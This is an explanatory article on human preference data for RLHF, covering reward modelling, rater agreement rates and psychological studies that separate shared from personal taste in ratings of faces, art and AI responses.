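# How much of human preference data reflects consensus and how much reflects individual taste

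## Preference data and the reasons raters disagree

Preference data record how people judge the output of AI models, either by choosing among two or more responses or by scoring each one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to train the models to give answers that people like. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers who use it generally combine the judgments of many raters (also known as labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) into one body of training data. They may track who made each judgment to check the quality of the work, but training usually doesn't use that information.

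Pooling does little harm if raters disagree only because some of them were tired or misread an answer, but much more if they want different things. Developers rely most on human choices in the tasks that leave the most room for taste. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which presents an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, that nobody can easily check whether a story is engaging, since its creativity, pace and plot are matters of preference.

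### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work on RLHF. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps. First, hired raters wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained a language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. Next, raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Last, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its responses earned higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Developers can repeat the last two steps, with raters comparing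 responses from the newest model each time.

Raters in different projects do not all answer the same question. Ouyang and colleagues told their roughly 40 contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted, so a choice in that dataset is partly a guess about someone else's wishes. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model. At each turn, the crowdworker picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. For the harmlessness data, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one point about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so it mostly reflected the preferences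 of a small group.

Ordinary users now supply preference data too. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, notes that ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side, the public website Arena lets visitors vote between two models or declare a tie, and other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Raters often mark on a scale how much better the winner is, but developers commonly discard that detail. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so strong preferences counted no more than moderate ones. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. People outside the companies also don't know how much of the data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

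### One scale for everybody

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the average log probability it assigns to the raters' actual choices. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

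The formula allows for disagreement. When two responses' scores differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the lower-scoring one about 27% of the time. But it treats those choices as chance and gives every rater the same 27% probability of making one, because r(A) doesn't depend on who is choosing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, identifies the implicit assumption that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, makes the same assumption because its derivation uses the same formula.

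One common refinement gives each rater a number, β, that multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. The lower a rater's β, the closer their choices are to random. This is a sensible way to handle carelessness, but as long as β is positive, every rater still leans towards the same response, so someone with consistent but unusual tastes looks unreliable.

### Four reasons for a choice

Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. Response A is the single word "Paris". Response B also names Paris, adds that it has been the capital since 987 and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The rater in the example prefers the longer answer, but other raters might not.

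Some of the variation in judgments, the shared component, comes from responses that all raters tend to rank alike. If a third response said "Lyon", practically everybody would reject it, in any country and on any day. The shared component also includes milder tendencies, such as any general liking for a little context.

Groups of raters can also rank the items differently from one another, and that part is the cultural component. Raters in one country might find the single word curt while raters in another find the Eiffel Tower padding. (The example is invented. Whether countries differ in this way over length is something to measure.)

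Some raters also differ from others in the same group. A rater who likes short answers, for example, will pick "Paris" again next month. Differences like this make up the personal component, and they are distinctive because they last.

The remaining component of disagreement is unstable, meaning that it changes when the same rater judges the same item again. A rater may be more hurried one day than the next, or the screen layout may tip a close decision. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters of an earlier NVIDIA dataset preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The response that people read last may make a stronger impression, but better models may also have written more of the second responses.

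Consensus is the shared component of ratings, and individual taste is the personal component. The cultural component falls somewhere between them, and instability is neither consensus nor taste. Psychologists estimate a variance component for each part, which is the amount it adds to the total variation in ratings. Developers of AI models have mostly published simpler measures.

### How often raters agree

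That simpler figure is the agreement rate, which is how often two raters who judge the same pair of responses choose the same one. Raters who chose at random would agree 50% of the time.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used a harder test, comparing people's choices among four texts, where guessing gives 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task, and they wrote that such questions have no unambiguous right answer.

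In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had raters choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves only slightly more often, at 73%, ranging from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. This suggests that discussion can resolve much of the disagreement, but not whether people noticed something they had overlooked or simply gave way.

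In one of their examples, seven raters compared two summaries of a post about a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. She fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, but mentions her trouble with the bridal party. The other contains no errors but misses the general point of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this case to show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. They ranked a summary's "essence" above its accuracy in their instructions, but also told raters that there were no hard and fast rules for trading off one against another, so seven people could all read carefully and still disagree.

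For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. Bai and colleagues reported about 63%, but that figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. The companies also hired differently. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers on a trial task, while Anthropic did not filter on agreement. A team that hires people who agree with it should expect a higher agreement rate, regardless of how much the wider public agrees.

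Recent figures are similar. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of Chinese-language responses, and any two of them agreed between 77% and 80% of the time. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, such as documents and slides, and spent over an hour on each comparison on average. They agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one rater declared a tie and the other picked a winner. So experts who take an hour agree about as often as contractors did over Reddit summaries. The comparison is loose, because agreement in *GDPval* varied by model and was highest for the less capable ones, whose work experts could more easily tell from a human's. As models improve, close pairs become more common, so agreement may fall even if the raters don't change.

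Some reported agreement figures are much higher, but they were calculated after filtering out disagreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw judgments. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar judgments for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart. Also dropping tasks with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. The 2025 dataset, which drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, has a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. Wang and colleagues explain that a large remaining disagreement suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The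 filter removes tasks with either problem without distinguishing between them, though the two are very different.

### Two crowds with the same agreement rate

Raters could agree 70% of the time even if they were all alike. Suppose each rater shown the two answers about Paris picks A at random with probability 0.816. The chance that two raters both pick A or both pick B is then 0.816² + 0.184² = 0.666 + 0.034, or 70%.

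If each rater's choice is instead fixed, with 81.6% always picking A and the other 18.4% always picking B, two raters drawn at random will still agree 70% of the time.

| | Every rater picks A with probability 0.816 | 81.6% of raters always pick A, the rest always pick B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that go to A | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Two different raters agree | 70% | 70% |
| A majority of three raters picks A | 91% | 91% |
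| The same rater, asked twice, makes the same choice | 70% | 100% |

In the first crowd, everyone has the same taste, and disagreement arises only because each person's choices vary from one time to the next. In the second, everyone chooses consistently, and nearly one person in five always prefers the other answer. The pooled choices look identical, so a reward model would learn the same score gap from both crowds, about 1.49.

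Asking more people does not show whether raters disagree because some make mistakes or because their tastes differ. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and they saw this as a way to get more reliable labels. It would be if the disagreement came from mistakes, but if it came from taste, the vote would raise agreement just as much by outvoting a minority who had made no mistake. For a single pair of responses, the only way to tell the two apart is to ask the same people again, provided they do not simply remember their earlier answers.

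An average agreement rate over a whole dataset is even harder to interpret. Raters who are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 60% also agree 70% of the time overall, and the even splits could again come from arbitrary choices or from two groups with stable, opposing preferences.

Real people fall somewhere between the two columns. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample, and some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same", which the scale also offered, but 68%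 is still far from the 100% that settled tastes would give.

That 68% is not comparable with the 70% or so from other studies, so the similarity does not show that stable taste hardly exists. The participants judged responses to their own past questions, so the study has no agreement rate between different people on the same pairs, and the other studies used different material and different raters. A proper comparison needs several people to judge the same items at least twice each, but most pairs in the summarisation and InstructGPT datasets were judged only once, by one person. Telling cultural from personal differences also requires a record of which groups the raters belong to, because the 18.4% who always pick B might all live in one country or be scattered across the world.

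## How rating differences are divided into shared, personal and unstable parts

Psychologists separate taste from inconsistency by having the same people judge the same items more than once. If every rater judges every item, which is called a crossed design, and does so again in a second session, a researcher can estimate how much of the variation in ratings is shared, how much is personal and how much is unstable. The method comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It has mainly been used in testing, where a student's score may depend on who marks the paper, which questions come up and what day it is.

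Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to beauty in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They recruited 95 women, most of them psychology students at the University of Vienna. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women rated 100 men's faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract paintings for how much they liked them, then rated everything again a week later. About half were told to follow their own taste, and the others were told to rate each picture as they thought people in general would.

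### The terms of the model

The model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = mean + item + rater + rater×item + session terms + error

Suppose the mean rating in a study is 3 and raters on average give one face 4.5, so its item term is +1.5. Anna is a strict rater who scores faces half a point lower than other people do on average, so her rater term is −0.5. She also likes this face one point more than its popularity and her strictness would predict, so her rater×item term for it is +1. The mean and these three terms add up to 5. In the first session Anna is distracted and gives the face a 4, an error of −1. A week later she gives it a 5, an error of 0.

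The session terms cover smaller changes between the two occasions. Everyone may give slightly higher ratings the second time, Anna may become stricter, or people in general may come to like one face more.

The shared component is the variance of the item term, the personal component is the variance of the rater×item term, and the unstable component is the combined variance of the session terms and error. If all raters ranked the faces identically and gave the same ratings every time, only the item and rater terms would vary.

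Researchers need the second session because of the last two steps in Anna's example. With one rating per face, they can work out how popular the face is and how strict Anna is, and subtract both, but they can't separate her personal liking for the face from her error. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial by Huebner, Skar and Huang, describes this limit, in which the highest-order interaction is confounded with the residual when each combination occurs only once. A second rating lets researchers separate the two because only her personal liking recurs, on average, from one rating to the next.

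"Stable" here only means stable for a week. Some of the women may also have remembered their earlier answers, which would make their taste look more stable than it was.

### Faces and abstract paintings

Leder and colleagues estimated the components separately for each kind of picture and each instruction. Percentages are shares of the total variance.

| Source of variation | Faces, own taste | Art, own taste | Faces, others' taste | Art, others' taste |
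|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.179 (44.7%) | 0.460 (15.9%) | 1.432 (50.7%) | 0.453 (17.9%) |
| Rater×item | 0.677 (25.7%) | 1.342 (46.5%) | 0.543 (19.2%) | 0.967 (38.2%) |
| Rater | 0.260 (9.9%) | 0.380 (13.2%) | 0.173 (6.1%) | 0.273 (10.8%) |
| Session | 0.008 (0.3%) | 0.011 (0.4%) | 0.008 (0.3%) | 0.005 (0.2%) |
| Session×rater | 0.030 (1.1%) | 0.034 (1.2%) | 0.116 (4.1%) | 0.049 (1.9%) |
| Session×item | 0.002 (0.1%) | 0.006 (0.2%) | 0.000 (0.0%) | 0.000 (0.0%) |
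| Error | 0.480 (18.2%) | 0.653 (22.6%) | 0.553 (19.6%) | 0.789 (31.1%) |

When the women followed their own taste, the shared component was the largest for faces, but for paintings the personal component was almost three times the shared one. Error was also larger for paintings, but not by enough to explain the difference. With only one session, the researchers would have had just the sum of the personal component and error for paintings, 1.342 + 0.653, or about 2.0, and could not have known that about two-thirds of it was taste.

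The women who rated for other people had a task similar to that of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, who were told to infer what the user had wanted. Rating for others reduced the personal component for paintings by 28%, but the shared component did not grow, and error rose. The women still disagreed with one another in stable ways about what other people like. They weren't especially accurate either, as their average ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.64 with the averages of the women who gave their own taste, compared with 0.98 for faces. So asking raters to set aside their own taste doesn't guarantee that they will converge on other people's.

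Leder and colleagues reported no margins of error for the components because they considered the usual ones misleading, so they could not test whether the components differed between the two instructions. The raters were all young women with little expertise in art.

### The beholder index

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp, who had brought this method to research on attractiveness ten years earlier, condensed the table into a single figure, the beholder index. It is the personal component as a share of the personal and shared components together:

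- faces: 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36
- abstract art: 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74

The index leaves out error, and runs from 0, if all stable differences in ranking are shared, to 1, if they are all personal. In Leder and colleagues' study of art ratings, personal taste explains 46.5% of the total variance, and about 75% of what is left after setting aside error and the smaller terms. At one point the paper mistakenly gives the 75% as a share of the total.

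Hönekopp also defined a second version, which counts the rater term as personal taste:

- faces: (0.677 + 0.260) / (0.677 + 0.260 + 1.179) = 0.44
- abstract art: (1.342 + 0.380) / (1.342 + 0.380 + 0.460) = 0.79

The right version depends on why some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates all abstract art highly may enjoy it more than other people do, which is a difference in taste, or she may just treat 5 as the middle of the scale. There is some evidence for the second explanation. When 44 people rated the beauty of computer-generated squares of random colours, their first and second ratings of the same square were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), yet some people still gave consistently higher ratings than others. The choice of version hardly matters for preference data, because a tendency to rate everything highly cannot affect which of two responses a person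 picks. From here on, "beholder index" means the version without the rater term.

The index depends on the items being rated as much as on the people rating them. Leder and colleagues used earlier ratings to choose faces and paintings that ranged from disliked to liked. If they had chosen more similar faces, halving the shared component, the index for faces would have risen from 0.36 to 0.53 even if nobody's personal taste had changed. The index for AI responses would rise in the same way as the worst responses disappear.

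### Why a high alpha does not mean shared taste

Before the beholder index, researchers on facial attractiveness usually reported Cronbach's alpha. Cronbach published it in 1951 to measure the reliability of tests with several questions, and face researchers applied it by treating each rater as a question. Alphas above 0.9 were common, and many took them to show that people largely agree about who is attractive. Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once more* that this misinterpreted the statistic, and that the field lacked the information needed to say whether shared or private taste mattered more. His own experiments provided that information by having raters judge the faces twice, and found the two about equally powerful.

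The problem is that alpha depends on the number of raters. If k raters have an average correlation of r with one another, and use the scale about equally widely, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the average correlation between raters is 0.20, alpha is 0.33 with two raters, 0.71 with ten, and 0.98 with 200. With 80 raters, alpha reaches 0.90 even if the average correlation is only 0.10.

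Leder and colleagues' paintings are a good test because the table shows how little of the taste was shared. Each of their groups had 47 or 48 women, and the average correlation between two women's ratings was between 0.19 and 0.21. The formula predicts an alpha of 0.92 for 47 raters with an average correlation of 0.20, which matches the alpha they found. Someone who saw only the alpha could conclude that the women had nearly identical taste in abstract art.

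Alpha estimates how closely the average ratings from these 47 women would match the averages from another 47 like them. Personal differences in liking for a painting mostly cancel out in an average, so the averages can be very reliable even when they describe few of the individuals well. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) draw the same distinction and recommend that researchers look at other measures.

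Another common measure, the correlation between each rater and the average of all the others, has a milder form of the same flaw. If 47 raters correlate at 0.20 with one another, each will correlate at about 0.43 with the average of the rest. *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality*, a later study of faces, used this measure alongside alphas of 0.98 to 0.99, which it presented as very high agreement between raters.

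A developer who averages enough ratings of AI responses will get scores that another large panel would reproduce. This reproducibility is useful, but it isn't evidence that the panel's members want the same thing.

### Adding culture

Leder and colleagues' model has no term for culture, and their sample would not have allowed one. Anything that young women in Vienna like and other people don't counts as shared taste in their table. Separating the cultural component takes raters from at least two groups and two more terms:

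rating = mean + item + group + group×item + rater + rater×item + session terms + error

The group term is there because people in one country may give higher ratings across the board. The group×item term records that they like particular items more than people elsewhere do, and its variance is the cultural component. The rater×item term now measures only how raters differ from others in their own group. (Anthropologists have a different tool, cultural consensus theory, for asking whether a group has a common set of answers in the first place.)

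Leaving out the group×item term spreads cultural differences over the other components, in proportions that depend on who took part. The item component reflects how much two randomly chosen raters agree. If a study has two groups of equal size, two random raters come from the same group about half the time, so about half of the cultural component is counted as shared and the other half as personal. With ten equal groups, only about a tenth would count as shared, and with one group, as in Vienna, all of it does. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of personal taste only because one recruited more widely.

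### How many raters and items

Generalizability theory uses the components for planning as well. A generalizability study estimates them, and a decision study then calculates how reliable an average would be with a different number of raters or items. Kishore (2026) gives the formulas in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use AI models to grade language learners. For the average rating of an item by n people who each rate it once, and leaving out the tiny session terms, the calculation comes to

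reliability = shared / (shared + (personal + error) / n)

This is called the generalizability coefficient, and 0.8 is a conventional target. Leder and colleagues' components imply that reaching it takes four raters for faces and 18 for abstract paintings. If the absolute level of the rating matters as well as the ranking, the rater component also counts as error, and those 18 raters reach only 0.78.

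Repeat ratings do little to make an average more reliable. If each person rates every painting twice, 15 people are needed instead of 18, but the number of ratings per painting rises from 18 to 30. A developer who wants only a reliable average is better off paying for new raters, which may be one reason preference datasets so seldom contain repeats.

Kishore uses simulated data to show that repeating the same judge adds little reliability. Three AI models grade 120 written requests, using four wordings of the same instructions and running each combination five times. The five runs of any one combination agree closely, with a typical alpha of 0.93. But the reliability of a single grade is 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable, and averaging five runs raises it only to 0.78. Averaging four grades, from two models with two wordings each, raises it to 0.88. Kishore also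 made all three models reward length more than the human graders do. None of the reliability figures reveal this bias, because a bias that every judge has looks the same as consensus. With human raters too, the shared component includes any mistakes they have in common.

When comparing AI systems, rating more items can't make up for having too few raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated the emoji summaries that eight AI models produced for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings in all. The raters disagreed about which models were better, and dropping one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. A conventional analysis, which in effect treats these three people as the only ones who matter, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample from a larger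 population, no pair differed significantly. A rater's liking for one model's style carries over from sentence to sentence, so only more raters can average it out. They calculated that a reliability of 0.8 would require 27 raters, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of sentences.

The figure of 27 is probably too optimistic. In the study's analysis of variance, the disagreement among raters about the models was larger than the differences between the models. By the standard formula, that leaves no shared component for additional raters to uncover. The study is still useful because it shows that researchers can measure a rater's taste for a kind of response without exact repeats, provided they know who gave each rating. No rater judged the same summary twice, but each judged 290 summaries from every model, and those served as repeats for the model's general style. One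 rater gave an extra third of a point for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference.

Estimating the shared, personal and unstable components takes a larger study than getting a reliable average rating. Simulations in which the true values were known suggest using at least 60 raters and 30 items, with each item rated at least twice. With only ten items, estimates were imprecise even with 100 raters. Two sessions are a bare minimum. When 19 people rated the beauty of the same 66 faces ten times, the estimated share of personal taste ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6 depending on which two rounds were used, and it stabilized after about six rounds. Leder and colleagues had plenty of items, but fewer than 60 raters per group and only two sessions. Their gap between 0.36 and 0.74 is too large to be explained by that kind of uncertainty, but a gap of 0.1 might not be.

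### From ratings to choices

Most preference data consist of choices, so the model needs some adjustment. Statisticians use a logistic mixed model, which puts the terms on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds that a rater chooses A over B = (item A − item B) + (her personal term for A − her personal term for B)

Without the personal terms, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the item terms are its scores. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) describes software that fits this version and can add a constant for the order in which the options appear. The constant keeps a general habit of choosing the second response from distorting the scores.

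The rater term has dropped out. If Anna scores everything half a point lower than other people, the difference between her scores for A and B stays the same. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics, Cattelan (2012) points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Choices alone therefore cannot show that a user finds both responses useless.

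For the same reason, facts about a rater matter only if they affect some items more than others. Cattelan's example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna who chose between pairs of foreign universities for a semester abroad. London was the favorite, beating Paris by 186 votes to 91, with 26 undecided. But students who spoke good French leaned towards Paris, and for one who also spoke good English and specialized in management, the model put London only slightly ahead, at 46% to 41%. The model could not include a student's age on its own, since age would add the same amount to every university. It could include age only as an effect on the preference for particular universities, for example if older students liked Stockholm more.

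Some studies of choices do include a term for each rater, but it means something else. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology each compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without this training. The statistical model had a term for each pair and each rater, and predicted whether the rater would choose the reasoning model's story. A rater's term therefore measured a general preference for one type of model, which is a form of personal taste. One student chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37%. Raters varied more than pairs in 12 of the 18 analyses, and the median variance was 0.38 for raters and 0.28 for pairs. If the statistical model had instead predicted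 whether the rater would choose the story on the left, the same term would have measured a tendency to choose the left or right story regardless of which model wrote it.

The error term also changes, because a choice shows only which option came out ahead, so the scale has no natural unit. If a rater compares two hidden scores with some random noise added, doubling both the scores and the noise would leave her choices unchanged. Statisticians therefore fix the size of the noise. In a logistic model, its variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) explains that this theoretical value follows from the type of model and does not have to be estimated. Because the error component is fixed, careless raters make the other components smaller instead of increasing it. The beholder index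 is unaffected if the carelessness affects all comparisons equally, since the personal and shared components then shrink in the same proportion.

Setting the noise variance to a fixed value doesn't remove the need for repeated ratings. Each student in the story study saw each pair once, so a lasting fondness for a particular story and a momentary whim would look the same in the data. Using the median estimates, raters' general leanings account for roughly 10% of the variance on the log-odds scale, and differences between pairs account for 7%. The other 83% is the fixed residual, and nobody can tell how much of it is taste.

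Leder and colleagues' components give an idea of what repeats would add. Suppose that a woman shown two of the faces, or two of the paintings, simply chooses the one she would have rated higher, and that all the terms follow bell curves. Her choices would then look like this:

| | Faces | Abstract art |
|---|---|---|
| Beholder index | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Two women make the same choice | 67% | 56% |
| The same woman makes the same choice a week later | 79% | 76% |

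The 67% for faces is in the range of agreement rates that AI developers report. On its own, it would also fit an index of 0, which would mean that everyone shares one taste and makes more errors, but the 79% rules that out.

Ordinary preference datasets rarely allow this, and what a researcher can learn depends on what the developer collected:

| What the dataset contains | What a researcher can separate |
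|---|---|
| One choice per pair, no record of who made it | None of the components, only average leanings such as a preference for longer answers |
| Several raters per pair, each choosing once | The shared component from everything else |
| The same, with a label for each rater | Also each rater's steady leaning towards a kind of response |
| The same, with each rater's country or other group | Also the cultural component |
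| The same, with repeated choices by the same raters | Also the personal component from the unstable one |

Most pairs in the early OpenAI datasets had a single rater, which puts them near the top of the table. The many comparisons taken from one rater's ranking can't contradict each other, because the rater made that ranking in one sitting, so they don't count as repeated judgments. Treating them as separate choices would make a rater's passing mood look like stable taste.

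Published analyses often have no term for the rater. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) models people's votes between pairs of AI answers to research questions. For one dataset of 169 votes, the final model has terms for the academic field and for differences between the two answers, but none for the voter. Any difference between voters in how much they value citations therefore goes into the residual.

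A dataset would not have to be huge to separate the shared, personal and unstable parts of preference. If 60 raters each judged 30 pairs twice, they would produce 3,600 choices. By comparison, NVIDIA's 2025 dataset drew on more than 6,400 raters. More than 3,600 choices would be needed, because a choice between two responses carries less information than a rating from 1 to 7, and comparing several cultures would require more still.

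## Laboratory studies of taste in faces, art and voices

Psychologists have collected the repeated ratings that preference datasets lack, mostly for photographs of faces. Their raters did not judge AI responses, so any lesson for AI is an educated guess. But the studies give an idea of how much individual taste can affect ratings, and what makes that effect larger or smaller.

### Faces

Hönekopp ran three experiments with different sets of faces and different groups of raters. The raters first saw every face briefly to get a sense of the range, then scored each one for attractiveness from 1 to 7, and later scored them all again. Personal taste affected the ratings about as much as shared taste did, giving a beholder index of around 0.5. Kramer and colleagues note that alpha was 0.95 alongside this even split.

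Ratings of traits other than attractiveness also reflect both personal and shared taste. Kramer and colleagues had 60 students rate 200 photographs of celebrities on six traits, with ten students assigned to each trait. Personal and shared taste explained similar amounts of the variation in ratings of trustworthiness and dominance. Ten raters per trait are too few for a precise estimate, but a much larger study found a similar pattern.

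Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, combined 698,829 ratings from 39 studies in which 6,593 people judged 3,353 faces on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The faces included politicians, baseball players and computer-generated heads. Differences between the faces explained from 6.2% of the variation in ratings, for creativity, to 70.6%, for the trait that raters agreed on most. Raters largely agreed, for example, about whether a face was typical of its race or gender.

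The researchers sorted most of the traits into three broad dimensions: trustworthiness, dominance and youthful attractiveness. Averaged over the three, differences between faces explained 17.7% of the variation in ratings. Another 22.8% came from some raters giving higher scores than others overall, which can't affect a choice between two faces. The remaining variation, nearly 60%, mixed personal taste with error because most people had rated each face only once.

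To separate the two, Hehman and colleagues recruited another 211 people, who each rated 50 faces twice on a single trait. Personal taste explained between 32.1% (trustworthiness) and 39.5% (dominance) of the variation in ratings. For youthful attractiveness, it explained 34.1% and the faces themselves 31.6%, which gives a beholder index of 0.52, close to Hönekopp's result. However, each person gave both ratings in a single run of 100 trials, so some of this apparent taste may be memory of the first answer. If AI responses resembled faces in this respect, a rater's consistent preferences between responses would reflect personal taste about as much as shared taste.

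People are partly aware of how much others agree with them. Another 132 people judged how easy it is to tell each trait from a face, and raters tended to agree more on the traits these people called easy (a correlation of 0.62). But they thought attractiveness was easier to tell from a face than it was, judging by how much raters agreed on it. A rater who finds one of two AI responses obviously better could likewise be wrong about what other people would choose.

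### Where personal taste in faces comes from

In 2015, Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues studied where these personal differences come from. According to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), they first tested the face preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers online. They then had pairs of twins rate 200 faces.

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share half on average. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some respect, genes probably play a part. If both kinds are equally alike, the home they grew up in is the more likely cause. Any difference between identical twins must come from experiences they did not share or from measurement error.

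Genes accounted for 22% of the variation in face preferences, and the New Statesman (2015) attributes the other 78% to each person's own environment, which leaves nothing for the home that siblings share. Some of the 78% will be measurement error, but the result still suggests that people acquire their taste in faces from their own experience, and that even twins acquire different tastes.

Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalyzed the data, which also included ratings of scenes and abstract images. Averaged over the three kinds of picture, ratings by identical twins correlated at 0.64, by fraternal twins at 0.60, and by unrelated people of the same sex and similar age at 0.54. An identical twin is therefore only a slightly better guide to a person's taste than a stranger is. (The researchers left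 out people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which probably raised all three figures.)

They also measured how closely each person's ratings followed everyone else's average. Genes explained some of the variation in this for faces and scenes, but none for abstract images. So people may inherit some tendency to like what others like, at least for certain kinds of picture, without inheriting a liking for particular faces.

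If taste in AI responses develops the same way, a developer could learn little about it from a rater's family background and would have to observe the rater's own choices. However, the twins all came from the Australian Twin Registry, so the study cannot show how much the country where people grow up affects their taste.

### Landscapes, buildings, paintings and voices

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of image, each rated by a different group of people. Their measure of agreement was the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. Another team later recalculated it from the public data:

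| Images | Correlation with the average of the others |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

With reasonably large groups, a figure of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.7 between any two people, and 0.31 implies one just over 0.1. People repeated their own ratings about equally well for every kind of image, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement over art. In a second experiment, the same people rated landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about the landscapes.

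People in the study also pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorite images on the screen for longer, and the kinds of image ranked in a similar order. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' press statement *Beautiful nature* (2018) overstates the disagreement when it describes one person's favorite artwork as likely to be another's least favorite. That would require a negative correlation, and the correlation for art is low but positive.

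Raters who disagree with one another may also be inconsistent in their own judgments. *Quantifying idiosyncratic and shared contributions to judgment* (2020) compares faces, objects and complex patterns. People agreed with one another about faces but not about objects, although they were consistent in their judgments of both. They were neither consistent nor in agreement about the patterns. When raters disagree about two AI responses, their individual preferences could be consistent, as with the objects, or inconsistent, as with the patterns.

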